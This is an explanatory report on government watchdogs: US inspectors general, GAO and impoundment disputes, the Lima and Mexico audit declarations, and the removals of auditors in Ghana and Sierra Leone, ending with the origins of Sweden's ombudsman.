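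Not every choice fits this pattern. In May 2026, Government Executive's *Newest inspector general nominees show shift from overtly political backgrounds* reported that Trump had nominated Semann for Education and Don Berthiaume, a career IG official, for Justice. Mark Greenblatt, the dismissed Interior IG and a frequent critic of Trump's choices, called Berthiaume's nomination "a home run". But Trump withdrew Semann's name in September and nominated Priebe instead. Priebe had defended the mass dismissal of IGs, Newhouse reported in *Trump’s new Education IG nominee continues dizzying run of leadership changes* (2026).

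After the midterm elections the Senate began moving quickly on nominations, because Democrats take over the majority in January 2027. By Greenblatt's count, six of the White House's IG nominations were pending in the Senate, for Interior, Education, State, HUD, NASA and the General Services Administration. In one week in mid-November, Senate committees scheduled hearings or votes on four of the six nominees, a pace Greenblatt said he had never seen. Kirk promised independent oversight at his hearing. Soon afterwards PEER (2026), a group that supports public employees in environmental agencies, urged senators to reject him as unqualified. On 1 December Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation*, reported that the Senate was preparing to confirm a batch of nominees in one vote before the end of the year. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican,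 was keeping Trump's choice to lead GAO out of that batch. Any IG confirmed in December will have no fixed term, so the new majority will be able to question that IG but not reconsider the appointment.

### The budget request

Congress has protected IGs' budgets better than their posts. An IG's budget request can still be cut, but the Congressional Research Service describes a procedure meant to let Congress see who cut it. Each IG in the executive branch sends an estimate to the agency head, who sends a request to the president with any comments from the IG. The president's budget must then show Congress both the IG's original figure and the president's, and must include the IG's comments if the president's figure would "substantially inhibit" the office's work.

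The second safeguard is a separate appropriation account, which protects an IG's money after Congress has approved it. Presidentially appointed IGs have one, so an agency head cannot move their funds elsewhere without formal procedures that involve the appropriations committees. IGs appointed by agency heads generally share the agency's account, which leaves their funds more exposed to such transfers.

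Both safeguards had some effect on the budget for fiscal 2027. Trump requested an average of 12% less for cabinet departments' IGs than they had received in 2024. The proposed cuts were largest at Interior and Justice (28% each) and Commerce (21%), and smallest at Health and Human Services (2%), State (4%) and Defense (6%). The Transportation IG's office, facing a 13% cut, told Congress in the statute's words that the proposed budget would "substantially inhibit" its work. Congress had rejected earlier requests for cuts, and average funding had not fallen since fiscal 2024.

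Piper considers the cuts systematic because the five offices with the steepest combined losses of money and staff had no IG and no nominee. Health and Human Services and Defense, by contrast, had newly confirmed Trump appointees. The State Department weakens the pattern because it also had no confirmed IG but faced one of the smallest cuts.

The procedure works only if the White House follows it, and Senate staff who investigated in 2018 doubted that it always did, according to the Congressional Research Service. Watchdogs also cannot spend appropriated money until the White House budget office releases it, and in 2025 that office at first refused to release the IG council's funds.

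### Staff and output

An IG's office can lose auditors even when its budget isn't cut, because the administration can pay staff to leave, lay them off or leave vacancies unfilled without a vote in Congress. Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that by the end of May 2026, IG offices in cabinet departments had on average 19% fewer staff than in December 2024. The administration had not expected to reach that level until the end of fiscal 2027. The largest losses were at Treasury (31%), Education (28%) and HUD (25%).

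Pasternak's figure, from March 2026, is a fall of about 12%. It is earlier than the Partnership's and covers IG staff as a whole, so large offices count for more. The Partnership averages across departments, which gives Treasury's office, with 156 people, the same weight as Defense's, with about 1,600.

The Partnership also counted the audit and investigative reports listed in IGs' mandatory semiannual reports to Congress for October 2025 to March 2026, and compared them with the average for 2020 to 2024. The average department issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports. Eleven departments published fewer audits and two published more. Education had the largest fall in audits, at 66%. The largest falls in investigations were at HUD (59%), Treasury (55%) and Education (54%), the three offices that had lost the most staff. The Partnership attributes these falls to short-staffed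 offices dropping investigations first, because most are optional.

The government shutdown complicates the comparison because it lasted 43 days in October and November 2025, nearly a quarter of the half-year that the Partnership examined. The Partnership links the shutdown to the late publication of the previous six-monthly reports, which took 106 days instead of the usual 53. The shutdown probably delayed audits too, and a 15% fall is small enough for it to account for much of the drop. It cannot easily explain why investigations fell by more than half in three departments and much less in most others. Staff losses fit that pattern better, though three offices are a small sample.

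The counts also depend on when reports are finished. An office that normally finishes twelve audits in six months will show a fall of a third if four of them slip into April. Every report also counts equally, although one audit of a whole programme may be worth ten audits of single buildings. The Partnership sees little reason to think that the offices have switched to fewer, more ambitious reports, but it did not test this. The counts could equally understate the decline, because the Veterans Affairs report that lost its sections on missing doctors still counts as one report.

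## Access to records and the right to report

An IG's case usually starts with a complaint or a request for records and ends with a report on a public website. The law gives the IG some power at each stage, but someone else can usually slow the case down.

| Stage | What the IG may do | Who can delay or block it |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Read agency records about the programmes under review | Officials who hold the files and, in some departments, the head, on security grounds |
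| Subpoena | Demand documents from contractors and other outsiders | The recipient, until a court enforces the demand |
| Complaint | Hear employees in confidence | Managers who make complaining risky, or IG staff who close the case |
| Draft | Ask the agency for comments | Officials who answer late or classify passages |
| Final report | Post it online within three days | The IG, who can soften it, and officials who black out secrets |
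| Report to Congress | Write every six months, or at once about a serious problem | The agency head, who has to pass it on |

### The dispute over "all"

The 1978 Act gave IGs access to "all records" that an agency holds about the programmes they oversee. The Justice Department never questioned this access before 2010, according to Michael Horowitz, then its IG, in *Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight* (2015). His office had often read wiretaps and the evidence that prosecutors present in secret to grand juries, the panels that decide on charges.

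In 2010 and 2011, FBI lawyers decided that the IG had no right to either kind of record, or to certain consumer credit information. They listed about ten more categories that might be off limits. The objections delayed reviews of what information agencies had shared before the Boston Marathon bombing, of alleged retaliation against FBI whistleblowers, and of Operation Fast and Furious, in which federal agents let suspected smugglers buy guns. Horowitz eventually got the records, but sometimes only after months, and usually only after going to the department's leaders himself.

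The attorney general or the deputy could release the three disputed kinds of record only after deciding that the IG's review would help them manage the department. They therefore controlled the evidence for any review of their own decisions. In December 2014 Congress barred the department from spending money to deny the IG timely access. The FBI did not change its legal position, and Horowitz reported four more failures to produce records on time.

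In May 2014, before the spending ban, the deputy attorney general had asked the department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, to rule on the FBI's objections. The office's *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information* (2015) concluded that officials could give the IG the disputed records in most cases but not all, because three laws restricted disclosure and penalized officials who broke them. Lawyers usually assume that a general right of access does not override a specific prohibition unless Congress clearly says so, and the office thought the words "all records" were not clear enough. Officials could still use exceptions in the three laws when a review bore on the running of law enforcement or counterintelligence, but not when the connection was remote. The office found that the spending ban was also not clear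 enough to override the three laws.

The legal argument was reasonable, since grand jury secrecy protects witnesses and people whom prosecutors never charge, and an official who breaches it risks punishment for contempt. But the department under review would decide whether each request fitted an exception. Horowitz complained that "all" no longer meant "all". Preliminary research had found more than 1,000 laws that restrict disclosure, and the Commerce Department's IG had already been unable to complete an audit because agency lawyers thought handing over the records might break another law.

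The opinion showed Congress what wording it needed, and Congress passed a new spending ban. In 2016 the Office of Legal Counsel accepted, in *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General*, that the ban overrode the three laws for the rest of the fiscal year. The Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016 then made the change permanent and extended it to other inspectors general. Inspectors general now have access despite any other law, unless that law expressly mentions them and limits their access. Grand jury material has a separate procedure.

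### Stopping an inquiry on security grounds

The 2016 Act left an older exception in place. The heads of the Justice, Defense, Treasury and Homeland Security departments, the CIA director and the director of national intelligence can stop some inquiries. The attorney general, for example, may do so to protect undercover operations, open criminal cases or the national interest.

Openly stopping an inquiry is politically risky. A homeland security secretary who does so must give the IG written reasons, and the IG must then inform the president and Congress and say whether he agrees. A department can avoid these disclosures by asking the IG for more information instead of formally refusing.

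Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security IG, described something very similar in a letter to Congress of 2 March 2026, which Senator Gary Peters (2026) attached to his own letter. Cuffari listed 11 denials of access and accused the department of having "systematically obstructed" his work. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had let his staff use its enforcement database for about ten years, then cut them off in November 2025. After the 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump, Cuffari had also opened a review of threats to people under Secret Service protection. The department's intelligence office would not give him the routine security induction he needed for that review, although the agency that owned the intelligence had already approved his access.

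Other parts of the department offered extracts from their databases instead of direct access. Auditors working from an extract cannot easily tell what it leaves out. In a criminal investigation with national security implications, the department set conditions that Cuffari said would reveal details to people who might be connected to the case.

Kristi Noem, then the secretary, denied blocking Cuffari. She said he could have access to anything if he explained why he needed it, and complained that he wanted "unfettered access" to everything. The department's general counsel asked for further justification under a six-variable test and warned against fishing expeditions. Some caution about permanent access to live databases is reasonable, since they hold intelligence and a great deal of personal information. But Cuffari said he had never asked for unlimited access, and the general counsel cited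 no law that expressly restricted it. Cuffari is also hard to portray as a partisan opponent, since Trump appointed him in 2019 and spared him in the January 2025 firings of inspectors general.

Noem never formally used her power to stop an inquiry, but Tammy Duckworth, a Democratic senator, wrote that the department's general counsel had reminded the IG's staff of it, at least once by email. An official told Government Executive (2026) that the secretary could pause some inquiries. According to Cuffari, Noem then asked for a list of every pending matter, including criminal investigations, so that she could consider ending some. Such a list could show a secretary whether she was under investigation herself. By April Noem had left office, and ABC News' *DHS inspector general probing contracts handled by ex-Secretary Kristi Noem* (2026) reported that the IG was examining contracts she had handled.

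### Subpoenas and lawsuits

IGs can subpoena documents from a contractor or a bank, but the Act requires them to use other means with federal agencies, so a subpoena would not have helped Cuffari. An IG whose agency refuses access reports the refusal to the agency head and then to Congress.

Most IGs cannot compel testimony either, so an official who resigns can usually decline an interview. Horowitz later asked Congress to close this gap. The Pentagon's IG can subpoena witnesses, but not serving federal employees. When that office examined Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss an attack in Yemen, he declined an interview and sent a written statement.

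GAO's position is stronger on paper because a 1980 law lets its head, the comptroller general, sue for records. In 2001 two senior House Democrats asked GAO to find out whom Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force had met and what it had cost. Cheney refused to hand over most of the records. David Walker, the comptroller general, made a formal demand and reported the refusal to Congress and the president. The White House could have blocked a lawsuit by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's work, but it did not. Walker sued in February 2002, the first time a comptroller general had taken an executive official to court for records.

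Judge John Bates dismissed *Walker v. Cheney* that December without deciding whether GAO had a right to the records. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury. Walker had no personal stake, and Bates thought any injury to Congress was too vague, because neither house nor any committee had subpoenaed the records or authorised the lawsuit. Walker did not appeal.

After that ruling, a national auditor who is refused records can publicise the refusal, explain in the report what is missing, or persuade a committee to issue its own subpoena. A subpoena normally needs the support of the majority party, which is often the president's. In 2017 Congress restated GAO's right to sue, but a statute cannot waive the constitutional requirement that a plaintiff show an injury.

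### Complaints and fairness to the accused

The Act forbids reprisals against employees who complain to an IG. That protection matters most when the complaint is about someone who controls the employee's career.

On 30 September 2025 Hegseth ordered changes to how the armed forces handle such complaints, in a memo whose title referred to timeliness, transparency and due process. Reuters reported that he told senior officers the system had been "weaponized" and had put "complainers, ideologues and poor performers in the driver's seat". The Pentagon's IG was investigating Hegseth at the time over the Signal messages.

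The complaint about the old system has some merit. An officer may lose a promotion or a command while a case drags on, even if investigators eventually clear him. Hegseth made this argument about equal-opportunity complaints earlier in 2025, in remarks published by Joint Base San Antonio. Reuters reported that some current and former officials agreed that service members can use complaints to settle scores.

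The memo gives investigators seven working days to judge whether a complaint is credible, after which they must close it or open an investigation, according to Defense News' *What troops need to know about Hegseth’s new memos for the force*. Nextgov's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025) adds that Hegseth told the services to explore using AI, with human oversight, to meet the deadline. Investigators must update the complainant, the accused and the accused's commander every 14 days. They must also keep track of people who repeatedly file complaints without credible evidence. Complaints about events more than a year old need compelling new evidence. Careers should generally continue during an investigation.

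House Oversight Democrats (2025), writing with a colleague on the Armed Services Committee, objected to the requirement that the updates include the investigators' next steps. An accused officer who knows which witness investigators will interview next has time to pressure that witness. They also criticized the memo for lacking a definition of a frivolous complaint and a rule for what happens if nobody finishes the credibility check within seven days.

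They overstated their case when they cited a separate memo as evidence that Hegseth intended to eliminate anonymous whistleblower complaints. The Pentagon's *Implementation of Military Equal Opportunity and Equal Employment Opportunity Reform Plan* (2025) replaces anonymous reports with confidential ones only in the military's equal-opportunity programme. The memo on IG investigations does not ban anonymous complaints.

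Letting the accused continue their careers addresses the unfairness to them quite directly, though the memo allows exceptions in "limited circumstances" that it does not define. The short deadline is harder to justify. Checking a forged signature may take a day, but a complaint about a rigged contract may look baseless until somebody has read a year of invoices. A busy office that must decide within a week will probably close some complaints that need that much work.

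The CIA had a similar argument in 2007. Its IG, John Helgerson, had criticised the agency's interrogation of terrorism suspects and its failures before September 11, and some officers thought his investigators slow and biased. The director, Michael Hayden, had one of his aides examine the IG's work. Members of Congress objected that this could intimidate the office. In early 2008 Hayden announced that Helgerson had agreed to several changes, including a quality-control officer and an ombudsman to hear complaints about his investigators. Those changes were sensible enough, but the director's aide was a poor choice to lead the inquiry, because employees who had spoken to Helgerson in confidence could now wonder whether the director would learn what they had said.

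### From draft to publication

Before publishing an audit, an IG normally sends the agency a draft. GAO's auditing standards require auditors to seek the views of the responsible officials and include them in the report. This catches mistakes and lets readers see both sides of a disagreement. It also gives officials time to prepare their defence. If they take unreasonably long to reply, the auditors may publish without their comments and say so.

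Classification is a more effective obstacle, because the IG cannot override it. Helgerson finished his report on CIA interrogations in 2004, but the government released a largely readable version only in August 2009, after the American Civil Liberties Union sued for it.

By law, most IGs must post audits, inspections and evaluations on their websites within three days of sending the final versions to the agency head. The IGs for the CIA and the Intelligence Community have no explicit duty to do so. The Pentagon's IG issued the Signal report on 2 December 2025 and published it two days later. Hegseth claimed "total exoneration", but FactCheck.org's *Pentagon Inspector General Report Not ‘Total Exoneration’ for Hegseth* (2025) could quote the report's finding that his messages had put the mission and American pilots at risk.

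A requirement to post reports online depends on a working website. When the White House budget office withheld the inspectors general council's money in autumn 2025, the council's shared library of reports went offline for more than a month, along with several inspector general websites that the council hosted. The Congressional Research Service notes that the public also lost access to some online forms for reporting fraud.

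### Going around the agency head

IGs finish their semiannual reports to Congress by 30 April and 31 October. The agency head then has 30 days to send the report to Congress and 60 days to make it public, and may add comments but not alter the report. The reports list recommendations that the agency has not carried out, which makes it harder for managers to let them lapse. But semiannual reports are too slow for an emergency, and a government shutdown delayed one round in 2025.

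An IG reports urgent problems to the agency head in a seven-day letter, so called because the head must pass it to Congress within seven days. The Environmental Protection Agency's IG used one in September 2013, when the Chemical Safety Board, a small agency he also oversaw, would not give him records. A House committee held a hearing on the dispute in June 2014. The letter ensures that Congress hears about a problem but does not require anyone to act on it.

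### The complaint about Ukraine

In 2019 a complaint against the president tested a similar channel for intelligence staff. An employee with an "urgent concern", roughly a serious problem in an intelligence activity, could take it to the Intelligence Community's IG, who had 14 days to decide whether the complaint was credible. If it was, the statute required the director of national intelligence to send it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days, using the word "shall".

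On 12 August 2019 a CIA officer filed a complaint alleging that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, and that White House officials had restricted access to the record of the call. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community, judged the complaint credible and urgent. On 26 August, the last day allowed, he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence.

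Maguire should have forwarded the complaint to Congress by 2 September. Instead he consulted the White House, because the call might be covered by executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications confidential. He also consulted the Office of Legal Counsel, which advised that the complaint was not an "urgent concern", because the president was not a member of the intelligence community and a diplomatic call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. On that view, Maguire had no duty to forward it.

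Congress learned of the complaint from Atkinson, who wrote to the two committees on 9 September to tell them that it existed but not what it contained. Adam Schiff, the Democratic chairman of the House committee, issued a subpoena four days later and made the dispute public. Journalists soon established that the complaint concerned Trump and Ukraine. The committees received it on 25 September, 23 days after the deadline and a day after the House Speaker had announced an impeachment inquiry.

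The Office of Legal Counsel's reading was defensible, since Congress had written the procedure mainly for problems inside intelligence agencies. But that reading let the director, with advice from the administration's lawyers, overrule an IG on a complaint about the president. Nearly 70 IGs signed a letter asking the office to withdraw or change its opinion, partly because they feared whistleblowers would stop coming forward.

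Atkinson's letter worked because the chairman who received it could issue subpoenas and had a political reason to do so. A chairman from Trump's party might not have acted on it. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. In 2022 Congress gave IGs in the intelligence agencies sole authority to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern, which removed the legal ground for Maguire's delay. But complaints that an IG finds credible still go to Congress through the agency head, so a director who ignores the seven-day deadline can delay one until somebody tells the committees it exists.

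## National audit offices and the Lima Declaration

National auditors work outside the ministries they examine and usually send their reports straight to the legislature, so they do not have to go through an agency head.

In the United States this separation dates from the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921. Until then, Treasury officials audited federal spending, so the auditors belonged to the administration that had spent the money. The Act gave the work to a new office, now GAO, under a comptroller general. It also created the president's budget bureau, which later became the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In November 2026 Donald Trump nominated a deputy director of OMB to run GAO.

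Outside auditors see less of a ministry's daily work than internal auditors do, so most countries have both. The national auditor checks whether the internal auditors do their work properly.

### Westminster, court and board models

National audit offices mostly follow one of three designs. Britain, France and Japan are typical examples.

| Model | Who appoints | Who receives reports | Penalties |
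|---|---|---|---|
| Westminster (Britain) | The monarch, after a vote in the House of Commons on a motion that the prime minister and the chair of the Public Accounts Committee have agreed | The House of Commons | None |
| Court (France) | The president appoints the court's head; its members are judges | Parliament, the government and the public | Fines of up to six months' pay for officials who mishandle public money |
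| Board (Japan) | The cabinet, with the consent of both houses, appoints three commissioners | Parliament, through the cabinet | No fines, but the board can ask a ministry to discipline an official |

A Westminster auditor depends heavily on the parliamentary committee that reads its reports. In Britain, an opposition member chairs the committee, which questions senior civil servants in public, so those officials have a reason to take the auditor seriously. The auditor serves a single ten-year term, and only a request from both houses can end it early. But one person runs the office, so a single bad appointment can damage it.

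Audit courts are harder to capture that way because their members have the job security of judges. Unlike a British auditor, these courts can also punish. They must follow judicial procedure before fining anyone, and in practice the fines fall on officials and seldom on the ministers above them. On a board, several members must agree on the findings, which protects the office from one timid or partisan head but also lets cautious members weaken a report. The European Court of Auditors, despite its name, works as a board and cannot penalise anybody.

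### The Lima and Mexico declarations

In October 1977, the congress of the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI) in Lima adopted the Lima Declaration, which set out what all these designs should have in common. The Declaration states that an audit office needs "functional and organisational independence", though it concedes that no state institution can be absolutely independent, because it is part of the state. The constitution should establish the office and specify how its head can be removed, and a supreme court should protect the office from interference. The office should be able to request funds directly from whoever decides the national budget, see all the records it needs, and report to parliament and the public every year.

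Thirty years later, INTOSAI's congress in Mexico turned these ideas into eight principles:

1. A legal framework for the office that the government applies in practice.
2. Secure tenure for its head or members, and immunity for what they do in the normal course of their work.
3. A broad mandate and full discretion over what to audit and how.
4. Unrestricted access to information.
5. A right and a duty to report.
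6. Freedom to decide what reports contain, when they appear and how the office publishes them.
7. Effective ways to follow up recommendations.
8. Control over its own money, staff and management, with enough of each.

Principle 2 calls for long, fixed terms and a removal process independent of the executive. It does not mention suspension or compulsory leave, which governments in Ghana and Sierra Leone later used.

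Neither declaration binds a government. Auditors wrote them at their own congresses, and no state signed or ratified either. In December 2011 the UN General Assembly took note of both "with appreciation" in resolution 66/209 and encouraged member states to apply their principles, in a manner consistent with their national institutions. It repeated the encouragement in resolution 69/228 in 2014. Such resolutions are recommendations, and the phrase about national institutions gives a reluctant government wide discretion. Nobody can take a government to court for breaking the declarations, but an auditor under pressure can cite them, and a foreign donor can ask why a government ignores them.

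### Measuring independence

The World Bank published an index of audit independence in 2021. Bank staff scored 118 countries out of ten, using ten indicators based largely on the Mexico principles, including the appointment of the head, control over money and staff, and access to records. Only Seychelles and South Africa reached the top category.

The INTOSAI Development Initiative, which supports audit offices in poorer countries, surveys auditors worldwide every three years. The share who reported timely and unrestricted access to information fell from about 70% in 2017 to under half in 2020. Auditors answer the survey themselves, so part of the fall may reflect different respondents, the pandemic or greater willingness to complain. But the fall is large, and auditors are best placed to know whether they have access.

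Outside assessors can compare countries consistently, but they rely heavily on laws and formal procedures. Auditors know what happens in practice, but those who fear the government may not answer a questionnaire candidly.

### The comptroller general's protections

The American comptroller general has much stronger protection than an inspector general. According to Goldsmith's *Is the Eric Ueland Nomination for Comptroller General a Threat to Congress?* (2026), he serves a single 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him. Congress can remove him by impeachment or by a joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A joint resolution must be based on permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, a felony or conduct involving moral turpitude.

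According to GAO's *Acting U.S. Comptroller General*, the departing comptroller general, rather than the president, designates a temporary replacement from inside the office, who has the full powers of the post until the Senate confirms a successor. Gene Dodaro chose Orice Williams Brown before his term ended on 29 December 2025. According to Lawrence (2026) in *Is the GAO the Next Battlefield*, an acting head can serve for a long time, as James Hinchman did for 25 months in the 1990s.

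*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) showed a drawback of this protection. A 1985 law had set yearly limits on the federal deficit. If the deficit was going to exceed the limit, the comptroller general, then Charles Bowsher, would decide how much to cut from each programme, and the president had to carry out the cuts. Congressman Mike Synar sued, and the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the arrangement was unconstitutional. Deciding the cuts was executive work because it meant carrying out a law, and Congress could not give such work to an officer it had the power to remove.

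Justice Byron White thought the danger was mostly theoretical. Congress had never removed a comptroller general, and doing so would require either the president's agreement or two-thirds of both houses. The majority answered that words like "inefficiency" could cover many kinds of disagreement with Congress, and that an officer who could lose the job that way would not feel independent. White was more persuasive about how removal works in practice, but the ruling stands, and Congress soon gave the power over automatic cuts to OMB.

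GAO may therefore audit, investigate and advise, but it may not make binding decisions that carry out the law. This limit also protects GAO, because in *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court let the president dismiss officials who exercise executive power, and GAO can argue that it exercises none. America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, has challenged that defence. It sued for GAO's records on the theory that GAO is an executive agency, according to POGO, a group that campaigns for government oversight. If a court accepted that theory, the president would have a good argument for dismissing the comptroller general.

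### The dispute over withheld money

GAO has had its worst conflict with the Trump administration over impoundment, in which a president refuses to spend money that Congress has approved. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the president can ask Congress to cancel spending and can hold the money back for up to 45 days while Congress considers the request. If Congress does nothing, the president must release the money. GAO reviews each request and also looks for money that the administration is withholding without a request.

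GAO had 39 impoundment investigations open by the end of April 2025, according to *In Response to Questioning by Sen. Murray*, published by the senator's office. Dodaro told senators that only three agencies had supplied the information he needed and that OMB had not been responsive, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration unresponsive in 39 federal watchdog investigations*.

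Auditors can sometimes work without an agency's cooperation. When GAO examined Head Start, which provides early education for poor children, it used public spending data. Taxpayers for Common Sense reported that from mid-January to mid-April 2025 the health department paid out about 65% as much Head Start money as in the same period of 2024. The law required the department to pay out most of the money, so GAO concluded that it had withheld funds illegally. Over the year GAO also found that agencies had illegally withheld money for electric vehicle chargers, medical research grants, disaster relief, and libraries and museums, according to the news site Talking Points Memo.

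The practice continued despite these findings. On 25 September 2026 Trump asked Congress to cancel $810 million for health, education and other programmes. The money was due to expire on 30 September, and the House was in recess until after the November elections. This is known as a pocket rescission, in which the president makes his request so late that the money expires before Congress can respond.

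GAO answered four days later in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, which concluded that the Act lets a president delay spending but not withhold money until it expires, because he must release it unless Congress votes to cancel it. The White House argued that the Act does not expressly forbid late requests to cancel funds. That reading would let the president cancel any spending he could hold back until September without Congress's approval, which is hard to reconcile with a law that Congress passed to restrain impoundment.

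Russell Vought, the director of OMB, replied that GAO was "hyper partisan" and based its legal views on which party holds the White House. But Lawrence points out that GAO also raised legal problems with payments under Barack Obama's health care law and with Joe Biden's student loan forgiveness. According to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026), the opinion was unlikely to have practical effect unless GAO went to court.

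### Whether GAO will sue

The 1974 Act lets the comptroller general sue to make the government release money. Dodaro said in early 2025 that he was preparing for a possible case, MeriTalk reported, and by November 2026 members of both parties were pressing GAO to bring one. The only precedent is from 1975, when Comptroller General Elmer Staats sued over withheld housing money. The Ford administration released the money before a judge ruled.

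GAO has reasons to hesitate to sue. The comptroller general must first notify Congress and then wait 25 days while it is in session, and a pocket rescission leaves only a few days before the funds expire. A judge might also dismiss the case for lack of a concrete injury, as happened in *Walker v. Cheney*. *Bowsher* raises a more serious problem. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court treated lawsuits that enforce public law as executive work, so the government could argue that an agent of Congress may not file them. If GAO lost on that ground, it could never again credibly threaten to sue.

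On the other hand, there may be nobody else who can sue. Spending disputes often lack a clearly injured party, as Brookings explains, and people who do lose money may not be allowed to sue. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration cancel more than $4 billion in foreign aid, saying the government had made a sufficient showing that the law did not allow the recipients' lawsuit. The order was provisional, and housing groups have since challenged part of the 2026 cancellation, according to Roll Call's *Housing groups challenge Trump funding clawback* (2026). But if the Court's view becomes final, the comptroller general's power to sue may be the only way to enforce parts of the Act.

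Keeping the power to sue in reserve made sense while presidents released money when GAO objected. OMB now dismisses GAO's opinions, so the threat of a lawsuit deters little, and the argument for suing is stronger than it was in 2025. But an acting head is in a weaker position to sue. Lawrence warned in January 2026 that the administration might reject the authority of anyone leading GAO temporarily.

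### The nomination of Eric Ueland

On 16 November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy for management at OMB, as comptroller general. Only the comptroller general can sue under the 1974 Act, so Ueland could rule out a lawsuit by declining to file one. He could also decide which investigations get staff and what GAO's legal opinions conclude. If the Senate confirms him in 2026, his term will run until 2041.

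Under an unusual procedure set by law, a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties recommends at least three people to the president when the post falls vacant. GAO says this procedure led to the appointments of comptrollers general in 1981, 1998 and 2010. Anderson (2026), in *GAO Watchdog*, reports that Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that handled the nomination, said that this time the commission never met to discuss candidates.

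It is less clear whether skipping the commission makes the nomination unlawful. The law requires the commission to recommend names, but GAO says only that presidents "typically" choose one of them. The Constitution gives the president the power to nominate, so a court might well treat the list as advice. Congress also bears some of the blame, because the post had been vacant for almost eleven months and the commission's members are congressional leaders.

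Ueland's experience is a serious argument for him. *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026) describes his years of work in the Senate, including as chief of staff to a majority leader and as Republican staff director of the Budget Committee. At his hearing on 19 November, he told senators "I'm not here as a plant" and said he had hardly discussed the job with Vought, according to *‘I’m not here as a plant.’* (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026). But in written answers to senators in 2025, before he joined OMB as deputy director, he supported Trump's position on "restoring impoundment authority". GAO has repeatedly found that Trump has no such authority, and Ueland would now be in charge of those findings.

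His defenders can say that the 15-year term would free him from Trump and Vought, since neither could dismiss him. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, doubted it. "I just can't imagine that he could withstand the pressure," he said, as quoted in Boggioni's *Trump GOP foe throws up major roadblock to key presidential appointee*. Secure tenure protects a comptroller general from future pressure, but the selection procedure matters so much because tenure does not remove his existing loyalties and makes a poor choice very hard to undo.

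More than 20 former inspectors general opposed Ueland. John Curtis, a Republican senator who had called the nomination too partisan, changed his mind after Ueland promised to protect GAO's independence. On 1 December the committee approved Ueland 8 to 7, along party lines. Tillis still kept Ueland out of the year-end group vote.

Tillis said his main objection was that nobody had consulted the Democrats. He called the fast-track process a "tactical nuclear weapon" on Senate norms, according to Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026). As of 5 December the nomination was still pending, but Ueland needed a separate vote in the few weeks before Democrats take over the Senate. Maggie Hassan, who will then chair the committee, plans to look for a candidate both parties can support.

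### Two auditors pushed out

Ghana and Sierra Leone gave their auditors general much the same protection against removal as senior judges, but both governments got around it by making the auditor general stop work before any formal removal.

Daniel Domelevo became Ghana's auditor general in December 2016. Ghana follows the Westminster model, but its auditor general, unlike British auditors, can disallow unlawful spending and order the people responsible to repay it. Domelevo used this power against Yaw Osafo-Maafo, a senior minister, over about $1 million that the government had paid to Kroll, a firm of investigators. Osafo-Maafo challenged the order in court and won.

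In mid-2020, while the two men were still in dispute, President Nana Akufo-Addo told Domelevo to take 123 working days of accumulated leave. Domelevo objected, and the president's office extended the leave to 167 days. A deputy ran the office in the meantime. When Domelevo came back in March 2021, the board of the audit service questioned his date of birth, which some records gave as 1960 and others as 1961. The president's office accepted 1960, which meant that he had passed the retirement age of 60 the previous June, and treated him as already retired.

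A government may legitimately enforce a retirement age, and the records of Domelevo's date of birth did conflict. But even by his own account he would have turned 60 in June 2021, so the leave had used up most of his remaining time in office. The constitutional procedure for removing him never began, because the government never said it was removing him. Ghana's Supreme Court ruled the order to take leave unconstitutional in May 2023, when Domelevo was already too old to return by either date of birth.

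In Sierra Leone, the government did use the formal procedure. In November 2021, President Julius Maada Bio suspended Lara Taylor-Pearce, the auditor general since 2011, and her deputy. Her office was due to publish its audit of the 2020 accounts within weeks. The audit questioned receipts for presidential travel abroad, and the office published it without her in December.

The constitution required a tribunal investigation and then a two-thirds vote in Parliament to remove her. The tribunal was not sworn in until March 2022, four months after the suspension, and it took more than two years to recommend her removal for professional misconduct, which she denied. When Parliament voted to remove her in December 2024, she had been out of office for three years, and she would have lost those years even if the tribunal had cleared her.

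Both constitutions made it hard to end an auditor's appointment but comparatively easy to stop the auditor from working. A court ruling came too late to help Domelevo, and the tribunal gave Taylor-Pearce a hearing only after she had lost control of her office. Taylor-Pearce would have benefited from a short limit on any suspension, after which the auditor returns to work unless the tribunal has ruled. Domelevo needed rules that only the auditor can decide when to take leave and that the auditor's date of birth is settled on the day of appointment.

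## Ombudsmen and the power to recommend

Most ombudsmen cannot issue binding orders, unlike Ghana's auditor general, who can order people to repay public money. Agencies usually follow ombudsmen's recommendations anyway. The rare refusals include some very expensive and politically awkward cases.

### From prosecutor to adviser

In 1713 Charles XII of Sweden was living in the Ottoman Empire, where he had fled after losing a battle to Russia. He appointed the first *ombudsman*, a Swedish word that roughly means "representative", to check that judges and officials at home obeyed the law. This official, later renamed the chancellor of justice, answered to the crown. After a coup in 1809, a new constitution had parliament elect its own watchdog, the Justitieombudsman, who could prosecute judges and officials who broke the law. His successors still can, though they now mostly publish criticism.

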